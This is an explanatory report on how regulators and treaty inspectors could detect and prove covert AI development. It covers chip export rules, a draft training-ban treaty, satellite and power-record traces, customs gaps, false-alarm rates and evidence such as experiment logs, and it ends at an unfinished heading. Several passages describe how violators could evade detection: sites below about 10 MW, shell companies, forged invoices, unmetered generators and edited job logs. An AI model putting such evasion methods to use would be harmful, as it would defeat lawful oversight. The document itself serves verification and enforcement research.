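# Finding and Proving Covert AI Development: Evidence, Investigative Powers and Informant Bounties

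## What is a covert AI project, and what must an enforcer prove?

A covert AI project is AI development that breaks a legal restriction and is concealed from whoever enforces that restriction. The enforcer could be a regulator, a prosecutor, a foreign state or a treaty body. Secrecy alone is usually lawful, as when companies keep unreleased models private or armed forces classify theirs. An enforcer must therefore prove both that the activity took place and that a rule in force at the time prohibited it.

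The US government already restricts who may buy or rent the most advanced AI chips, and some buyers evade the restrictions by smuggling. Researchers who think that much more capable AI could be catastrophic have also drafted treaties to halt its development. Governments would have little reason to sign one if a rival could secretly continue. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to detect two violations of such a treaty: unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. The paper says that a method should be very likely to detect a violation, and should do so before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. These aims conflict, because the earliest evidence would rarely convince a court.

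### Training, chips and the units of computing

An AI model consists of a large collection of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. A computer repeatedly feeds the model examples, compares its predictions with the right answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US congressional commission on China publishes for lawmakers, describes training as often the most computing-intensive part of building a model. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than its training needed, so a project is harder to detect once training ends.

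Most training takes place on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. The term "AI chips" covers GPUs and similar specialised processors. People measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic steps it takes. They measure the size of a data centre by its speed, often in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

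The length of a run is its total computation divided by the speed of the chips. Ten thousand H100s at full rated speed would perform 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) in about 28 hours. Real runs reach perhaps half that speed, so two or three days is more realistic. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*.

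An enforcer who waits for signs of a training run may thus arrive after it has finished, which is one reason to control the hardware as well. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight treaty proposals by purpose: stopping monitored data centres from breaking the rules, keeping newly made chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. The proposals focus mostly on data centres that inspectors already know about. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, because a small facility looks much like any other building.

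### Restrictions now in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, reminded exporters in May that they need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy on granting licences for some chips, so officials now judge certain exports to China case by case instead of starting from a presumption of refusal. An American chip in a Chinese data centre may therefore be there legally, and finding it proves little without the export paperwork.

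Until November 2026 a Chinese company could also leave the chips abroad and rent them over the internet. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes this as a loophole and reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, is under suspicion of selling such access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close it. (Its text writes "Super Intelligence" wherever older rules wrote "artificial intelligence", and means AI of every kind.)

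The remote-access rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies from the embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100-equivalents. This US measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Linked data centres count together towards this threshold. The rule also covers data centres that take on such customers after the chips have arrived, and operators who already serve them have 90 days to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

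None of this forbids training a model. A Chinese developer that rents less computing than the threshold, or uses Chinese chips, does not trigger the remote-access rule. The enforcer has to prove facts about a transaction, including who ultimately owns the customer, how much computing it received and what the supplier knew. US export regulations make the supplier's knowledge somewhat easier to prove, because they count awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and an official may infer that awareness from the supplier's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

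A compute threshold, by contrast, attaches duties to any training run above a certain size. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a developer whose general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train must notify the European Commission and accept extra obligations, such as testing the model for serious risks. The training itself is lawful but failing to report it is an offence, so the enforcer needs evidence of the run's size and evidence that the developer did not notify the Commission.

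### A proposed ban

No state has outlawed large training runs or general AI research. Such bans exist only as proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for one, written out article by article. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They call their numbers best guesses and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

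Their draft would set these limits:

| Activity | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs advance approval from US and Chinese inspectors, who monitor it |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Must stand in a declared, monitored facility |

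The draft's limits are low by current standards, and hardware that raises no question under today's law would be a serious violation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much training as the draft would allow. The limit on clusters is meant to make the limit on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² FLOP in a week but would need two years at full rated speed to reach 10²⁴. A customer who rented computing up to the threshold of the US remote-access rule could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days.

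The draft would also restrict research, including work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites, and advances in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue for it here because the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued, a cap on computing would offer less and less protection, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

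A research ban is much harder to enforce than a cap on computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. The draft would let anyone own twice that much without monitoring. The ban's wording is also hard to apply. Experts can agree on the number of FLOP in a training run, but they may well disagree about whether a new method would "significantly increase" a model's capabilities, and a defendant would exploit that disagreement.

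### Three kinds of violator

Scher has three violators of a research ban in mind, and the evidence that would expose one of them may be useless against another.

A state that runs a secret programme, such as a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, is the hardest case. It can guard its people well and put its chips in undeclared data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls such sites "dark compute" and treats detecting them as a critical challenge for any treaty. The state also controls the police and courts that would ordinarily investigate. Outsiders therefore need intelligence work or an insider who talks to learn that the programme exists. Scher expects those two sources to be the most effective against covert projects in general.

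An enforcer already knows where to find an established AI company. Under a ban, a firm such as OpenAI or DeepSeek could keep serving its existing models, so busy chips and a large technical staff would not prove a violation. The enforcer would have to establish what the chips and staff were doing, using internal records, training code and interviews. Scher considers such companies generally law-abiding, and many violations might be accidents or disputes over what the ban covers, so evidence of what managers knew matters a good deal.

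A few academics or hobbyists with strong convictions would leave almost no physical trace. Scher thinks they would make progress slowly, if at all, unless they found a quite new approach to AI. They might also give themselves away by publishing their results or organising events. If they don't, the investigation would resemble ordinary policing, in which officers get a tip, obtain a warrant and seize a laptop with the experiments on it.

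A real case could fit more than one of these descriptions, for instance if a government shelters a nominally private company. The number of violators is also hard to guess. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but he calls this figure speculative. He also expects AI systems to do more and more of the research. A secret project would then need fewer people, so fewer could report it, but it would still need chips.

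### From suspicion to proof

People often use "detection" to mean any one of four jobs. Suppose a company under a training ban releases a model much better than its declared training can explain. The enforcer has done the first job, which is to notice a possible violation. It still has to locate the site where the extra training happened, attribute that site to the company rather than to a supplier or an unrelated party, and prove that the work there broke the rule. Scher states that an unexplained gain in capability can only prompt an investigation, partly because nobody can yet predict with confidence how capable a given amount of training will make a model.

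The jobs don't have to come in that order. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten report, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. The data centres it had identified, in a search confined to large sites, housed only 15 per cent of the total, so most chips had a recorded owner but no known location. Reporters can photograph Megaspeed's office, by contrast, but it is still unclear whether the company broke a rule. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legal status of remote-access deals from before November 2026 "contestable".

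How much evidence is enough depends on what the enforcer wants to do with it. Domestic law, here in its American form, has a ladder of standards:

| Standard | Rough meaning | What it permits | Job it usually serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts point to a possible breach | Brief stops and further inquiry | Noticing |
| Probable cause | A fair chance that evidence of a crime is in a particular place | A search warrant | Locating |
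| Balance of probabilities | More likely than not | A civil penalty | Attributing and proving, in a civil case |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No other reasonable explanation remains | A criminal conviction | Attributing and proving, in a criminal case |

The same conduct can call for either of the last two. Under US export law, the government can seek a civil penalty for a violation, or prosecute if the violation was wilful. A case too weak for prison may still support a fine, and therefore a reward under any scheme that pays informants out of fines.

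Lawmakers can also reduce what an enforcer must prove. Under the draft agreement, unauthorised development above its limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developers intended. An American criminal court would not let prosecutors rely on such a mandatory presumption when intent is part of the crime. A national law implementing the treaty would do better to make a training run above the limits an offence in itself.

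There is often no court to apply a standard of proof between states. The draft would allow a short-notice inspection on "credible information". It would allow a state to act alone on "credible evidence" of a violation, with sabotage or military attack as a last resort. It defines twenty terms, but neither of these phrases. A council initially made up of the United States and China would review such an attack, but only afterwards and by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself.

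If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, a state that waited for courtroom proof could act too late, which is a case for a loose standard. But the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons stockpiles that investigators later could not find, and a hidden data centre would be easier to imagine and harder to rule out than a chemical arsenal. The draft does require an attack to be necessary and proportionate, but because of its presumption about intent, credible evidence of a single oversized training run could be enough to start one. The draft does not require that evidence to meet even the balance of probabilities, the standard a civil court would apply before imposing a fine.

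## What outside traces could reveal a hidden AI project?

Without an informant, an enforcer has to start with what is publicly visible or in other people's records. Satellites can photograph a project's buildings. Power companies, chip makers, customs offices and banks each hold some of its records, and colleagues may notice that its researchers have stopped talking about their work. These traces are strong for the largest data centres and weaker for smaller sites, and none of them shows what the chips are computing.

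Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever enough hardware exists to break an agreement, inspectors must control it. Each of the three purposes by which they sort treaty measures has its own test of success:

| Problem | Solved when | Last resort |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing escape from monitoring | No monitored site breaks the agreement | Shut the site down |
| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | Every new chip goes to a monitored site | Halt chip production |
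| Detecting hidden capacity | No site above the compute threshold is unknown | None |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to decide whether an agreement works, since without it inspectors would monitor only the hardware that owners chose to declare. Once a site has been found, shutting it down is technically easy. Halting chip production is also feasible, at least on paper, because so few companies can do the work. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms supply the fast memory that AI chips need.

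If chip tracking worked perfectly from the first day of a treaty, investigators would only have to search for chips sold before that day. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so each year the treaty is delayed would leave much more to find.

### Buildings and cooling equipment

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI data centres, recognises them in satellite images by an electrical substation, a row of backup generators and cooling units with fans on top. A factory or warehouse may have one of these, so analysts look for the combination.

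Epoch's analysts usually know roughly where to look for a data centre, but they would have no such starting point for an unannounced project. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while searching for one of Meta's.

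Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size by counting fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Where Epoch had another reference value, its estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. But misidentifying the equipment can make an estimate badly wrong. Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausible for a building that size.

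Analysts can estimate a data centre's capacity without the host country's help. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study a campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated that it had up to 286 MW of power for AI and about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre. But the evidence that much of the campus is for AI came from Huawei's own documentation, and they think the campus probably serves a mix of customers. Satellite images could not have shown whether anyone there was training a prohibited model.

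Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can detect sites down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site that large needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, yet its computers fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3 per cent of smaller ones, so several towers beside a small building would be unusual. Sites below 10 MW don't stand out in this way. The last column below shows how long each would take to reach the cap on new training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, assuming H100s run at half their rated speed.

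| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 2–3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 3–4 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | About 8 months |

A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container, so its operator could break the draft's training ban within a year without the site looking unusual from above.

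The 10 MW limit comes mainly from one open study. In 2025, Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are weak evidence for a limit at 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open research. They do not report how many other buildings the program wrongly identified as data centres, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country.

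Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures from more angles, but they still photograph only exteriors. They also need permission to enter the airspace, and a state with a secret programme is the least likely to give it.

### Heat and electricity

Infrared images can show that a building is giving off heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out when a data centre has started operating. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), suggest using infrared images together with inspections of suspect sites. But heat reveals little about what a building is used for, because a 10 MW cryptocurrency mine gives off about as much heat as a 10 MW AI data centre.

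Electricity records could also reveal a hidden project, though they have the same weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Computers in a data centre run day and night, so their demand stays high, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An analyst with a utility's records can search for this constant high demand.

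Many other customers also use a lot of power around the clock, including smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, the largest using up to 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is a manageable list, but the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 if the threshold is lowered to 0.1 MW. A data centre near that lower threshold also has a power demand similar to that of a mid-sized business with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations, and the United States has millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

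A domestic regulator may be able to demand a utility's records, but a foreign government needs cooperation. Scher and colleagues expect states to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. They also point out that public satellite images show the transmission lines to a very large site.

Both traces will weaken as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart report that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for five years, computing that needs 10 MW now would need about 1 MW, and a site running it would move from the top row of the table above to the middle one.

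Vibration sensors can detect cooling compressors, even underground ones, but someone has to place the sensors near the site. They can therefore confirm a suspicion but are little help in a search. Intercepting communications is also of limited use, because the heavy data traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building.

### Chip sales, owners and locations

Buying chips leaves a record, whatever the size of the site they go to. Baker and colleagues therefore think that tracking chips from owner to owner could expose a project even if its clusters were fairly small. Suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment also hold records that could point to an undeclared site. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations.

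No such global registry exists, but Epoch AI's ownership estimates give an idea of how much information one could start with. Epoch estimates a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, which differs from the number of physical chips. It could trace most of that total to an owner because a few buyers dominate the market. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025.

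Epoch names no owning company for 4.5 million of the 20.2 million. It attributes 1.12 million of these to Chinese buyers and the other 3.36 million to "Other", a category it describes as mainly smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further work could trace much of this and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit is very high, since a million H100s running at half speed would reach the draft treaty's training cap in about half an hour.

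Estimates of AI chip sales are uncertain. Most of the 90 per cent ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. Chip makers also record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, who may be a server assembler, so knowing a chip's first buyer doesn't establish where it ends up.

Far fewer chips have a known location. The 15 per cent that Koopmanschap and Barten report dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI had identified 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 44 per cent of global AI computing across 86 sites in September 2026. Its notes on method give an estimate of 46 per cent for 3 December, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The database now covers 99 sites.

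The located share has roughly tripled in a year as Epoch expanded its research. Most of the unlocated share is probably ordinary. Epoch gives priority to big sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them American, and says that many data centres below 100 MW are missing, so an enforcer couldn't treat a site's absence from the list as suspicious. Coverage is also weak in China, the country that most worries American officials. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

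A registry would let an enforcer compare the chips an owner had bought with the chips at its sites. A similar comparison has already turned up a gap at Megaspeed, the company suspected of selling Chinese customers access to chips. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained.

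A gap like that justifies questions but doesn't prove smuggling, because chips often spend weeks or months in warehouses, in transit or awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were operating, assuming a delay of one quarter. On that assumption, about 4 million had been sold but were not yet operating, about four times the million that Koopmanschap and Barten would expect to remain unaccounted for.

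Engineers have proposed that chips help prove their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow the area. The check can show that a chip has left Malaysia, for example, but it can't identify the building or what the chip is being used for. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because chips can break down or go offline.

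A less ambitious option is to require paperwork. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from a Washington think tank, drafts a notification requirement on AI chips for US export rules. Governments can also ask each other for help. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and that Malaysia's trade minister had formed a task force.

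### Customs records

When goods cross a border legally, the exporting and importing countries both record them, and a large gap between the two records can point to diversion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

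Trade data can be consistent with a hidden AI project but generally can't prove that one exists. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as one country recording where goods were made and the other recording their next port of call. Customs categories are also broad. When Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia surged in 2025, Tom's Hardware pointed out that customs codes alone cannot separate AI servers from cheap laptops.

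Records of individual shipments are more precise but less complete. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS also examined Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips. It counted only chips that the documents named, so its totals are almost certainly too low.

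Nobody knows how much chip smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations of smuggling to China up to the end of 2025 add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates the true figure at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. One of its two methods scales up the known cases using a guess at the share that comes to light. Its central guess is 25 per cent, chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The other method estimates sales by dealers inside China and gives a similar but even less certain total. An enforcer can't use these figures to judge how well customs data reveal smuggling, because the 25 per cent is itself a guess at how much gets detected.

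Even the low estimate of smuggled chips would fill 29 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the smallest size that satellites reliably detect. Under a training ban, none of these sites would necessarily house a covert AI project, since a buyer may want smuggled chips for advertising software or for running existing models.

### Payments

Bank records are most useful for linking a site to a person or company. A satellite image may reveal a data centre with no obvious owner, and payments can show who bought its land, chips and electricity. Scher suggests intelligence agencies could also use financial data to detect chip rentals and hiring.

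Epoch AI estimates that a large data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including land and buildings. At that rate, a 10 MW site would cost about $380 million. Spending that much would draw attention to a company with no visible business, but not to an established cloud provider.

Smaller projects involve less money. A site of 100 H100-equivalents would cost about $4 million at the same rate. Renting is cheaper. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours on H100s at half speed, which would cost about $1.1 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. A drug company or an investment fund could easily spend as much on lawful work, and the invoice would not show what the customer had trained. Only two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include financial intelligence.

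### Hiring and publications

A hidden project also needs skilled AI researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. An agency could track a group that size, and it would have reason to ask questions if twenty specialists in large-scale training left their jobs within a few months without naming a new employer.

Job changes are common, however. If the group had 30,000 people and a tenth of them moved each year, the agency would have 3,000 moves to examine. Researchers also take parental leave, start companies that don't yet have a name, or join lawful defence projects that forbid them to discuss their work. The trace will also become less useful if AI systems take over much of the research, as Scher expects.

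Missing publications have revealed a secret programme before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and he wrote to Stalin that this pointed to work on a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, collects and analyses scientific literature. Scher thinks the practice would be easy to apply to AI.

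Flyorov's inference would work better before a ban than after one. It worked for him because publishing was normal and carried no legal penalty. Under a ban on AI research, law-abiding researchers would also stop publishing on the prohibited subjects, so an enforcer would have to look for those who had stopped publishing and had not visibly taken up anything else. Many leading AI companies already keep their best methods secret, so even today a researcher who stops publishing may simply work for a company.

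### Why research is harder to detect than a large training run

A large training run needs thousands of chips in constant use for days or weeks, so it needs a building, a power supply and a lot of money. An experiment on a new training method may need none of these. A 2025 study by Barnett found that about half of the innovations in two leading models took less than 8 H100-equivalents. Scher puts the equivalent total computation at around 10²¹ FLOP.

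Eight H100s together draw about 10 kilowatts, a thousandth of the load at which satellite detection becomes reliable. At half their peak speed, they would perform 10²¹ FLOP in about three days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

The result of a research project is also easier to hide than the result of a training run. A training run produces weights, which are useful only when run on chips, while a research project may produce only an idea that fits on a page. If a known company later used that idea to train a permitted model, outsiders might see an unexpectedly capable model but no unusual building, purchase or power bill.

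A violator may not get very far with small experiments. People in the industry report that many ideas work in small tests but fail in large ones, so a team has to try the promising ones at greater scale. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the amount of computing used. To confirm such an idea, a team would need a larger cluster, which would make the team easier to detect. Barnett's finding also leaves the other half of the innovations, which took more computing, and the half that took less did not necessarily produce half of the progress.

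How much protection this gives is uncertain, because researchers disagree about how much a shortage of computing power slows AI research. The physical search would catch some projects when they run large tests, but it would miss most of the early work. An enforcer would depend on insiders to find that.

### How many alarms would be false?

Most of the traces above can also come from innocent activity, and hidden projects are presumably rare, so false alarms are a bigger problem than a test's accuracy suggests. In an invented example, an enforcer has a list of 10,000 candidate sites, of which 5 are hidden AI projects. Its test catches 90 per cent of hidden projects and wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent sites.

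The test would flag 4.5 of the 5 real projects on average, along with about 200 (2 per cent) of the other 9,995 sites. The enforcer would have a list of about 204 sites, and only 2.2 per cent of them would have a real project. Courts do not put a number on probable cause, but a 2.2 per cent chance falls far short of what an American judge would want before issuing a search warrant.

A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 4 real projects and 4 innocent sites, so half of the sites still flagged would be real projects. But it would also raise the number of real projects missed to an average of one out of 5.

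Independent evidence is hard to get, however. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of electricity. The two are independent for some innocent sites, but an undeclared cryptocurrency mine has heavy cooling and a flat demand for power, so it would probably look suspicious in both. Records of a different kind will usually add more than another picture of the same building. Chip purchase records would be a better second test here, because most cryptocurrency miners do not buy AI chips.

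If deliberate concealment cut the share of hidden projects that the first test catches from 90 to 30 per cent, the list would be almost as long, at about 201 sites, but fewer than 1 in 100 would be a real hidden project. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They say that how much concealment could achieve is very uncertain.

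Whether 200 false alarms are too many depends on how hard they are to check. A national regulator could telephone the owners, ask for invoices and visit the few who had no good answer. A state that suspected a rival would have to ask the rival's government for access to each site, and that government might become much less willing to grant it after the first few dozen sites turned out to be innocent factories.

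## Can a violation be proved without the source code or weights?

An inspector who gets into one of these suspicious buildings may find thousands of chips and no model. The case can still go ahead, because the rules cover the use and supply of computing rather than possession of code or weights. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs, and the US remote-access rule now in force restricts the supply of computing. Enforcing such rules requires proving who used the chips and how much computing they did, and sometimes also what the work was and what the people involved knew. Records and meters are often enough to prove the amount of computing, but the nature of the work and the violator's state of mind are harder to prove.

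### Why the code and weights may be missing

Developers guard their source code and weights closely. A thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of the training without paying for it, and the code contains methods competitors would like to have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that arms-control inspections have historically been acceptable only if they did not leak secrets that matter to a state's security. A government that let a rival's inspectors copy its best model would spread the technology the treaty was meant to contain.

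A violator can also delete the files or encrypt them. An employee could even carry them out on a portable drive, since a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes. Deletion is risky once an investigation has begun. Under US law, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. In a civil case, a judge may let the jury assume that deliberately destroyed files would have hurt the party that destroyed them.

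An enforcer who held the weights could tell how large the model is, but not when the developer trained it or on how much data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore proposes a "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure by which a developer can convince a verifier which data produced a given set of weights, but it only works if the developer cooperates.

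### What can stand in for them

| Evidence | What it can prove | How a violator could forge it or explain it away |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | Who bought the chips, and when | Shell companies, false invoices, a lawful use for the chips |
| Power records | That a site ran at a steady load on certain dates | Unmetered generators, another power-hungry business |
| Job schedules | Which account used how many chips, and for how long | Misleading job names, entries that an administrator has edited |
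| Experiment logs | That a job was training, and how large it was | Edited or missing entries |
| Messages | What people knew and intended | Code words, jokes, fake screenshots |
| Sworn testimony | Any element, if the witness saw it | Poor memory, a grudge, a lie |
| Unexplained gains in a model's abilities | That the declared training may be incomplete | Better data or methods, or training on another model's answers |

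Experiment logs are especially useful because an enforcer can calculate the size of a training run from them alone, without seeing the model. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, which is a word or part of a word in the training text. If a log records a model with 100 billion weights and 5.3 trillion training tokens, the run took about 6 × 10¹¹ × 5.3 × 10¹² ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, only those weights count.

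Scher expects such logs to exist even in illegal projects, because research is difficult and people need to record what they have tried. But a small project might keep all its notes on one laptop, which investigators would have to find.

Purchase records and witnesses have already exposed chip smuggling. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) describes three cases reported in 2024 that together involved nearly 10,000 H100s. The evidence came from procurement records, warehouse visits and interviews with smugglers. These were press investigations, which don't have to meet a court's standards, but a prosecutor could start from the same material.

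It is easy to forge one document but much harder to forge a whole set, because a false invoice also has to agree with the seller's accounts, the bank's records and the delivery company's. Baker and colleagues add that forgery is riskier when employees have a way to report it. They also suggest asking whether the owner's story makes commercial sense. For example, an AI company that says it spent $1 billion on weather simulations would need to explain why.

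An unexplained gain in ability is the weakest item in the table and can only prompt an investigation. A company can honestly say that it found a better method. That answer would be a defence under a cap on computing, but it could be an admission under a ban on research.

### Six layers of verification

Most of this evidence emerges after a violation. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches that states could set up in advance. They call them "layers" because each one, once fully developed, could verify compliance even if the others failed.

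| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Engineers usually cannot repair a design flaw after manufacture |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work | Estimates of computing are imprecise |
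| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

States could start using the three layers that rely on people fairly quickly. The technical layers will take longer, and Baker and colleagues expect that violators could evade them until researchers solve several open problems. Relying on security features in chips is also difficult because millions of chips already in use lack good ones. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

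Full verification has to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it was lawful, that the declared sites did nothing else, and that no undeclared sites exist. A violator needs to defeat only one of these checks, so Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest check. For a covert project, the weakest check is likely to be the search for undeclared sites.

The six layers are also designed for large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of AI chips working for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40 per cent of their rated speed would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft treaty's cap on new training runs is a quarter of that, so a run just above the cap could be too small for these methods to detect reliably.

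### Accounting for every chip-hour

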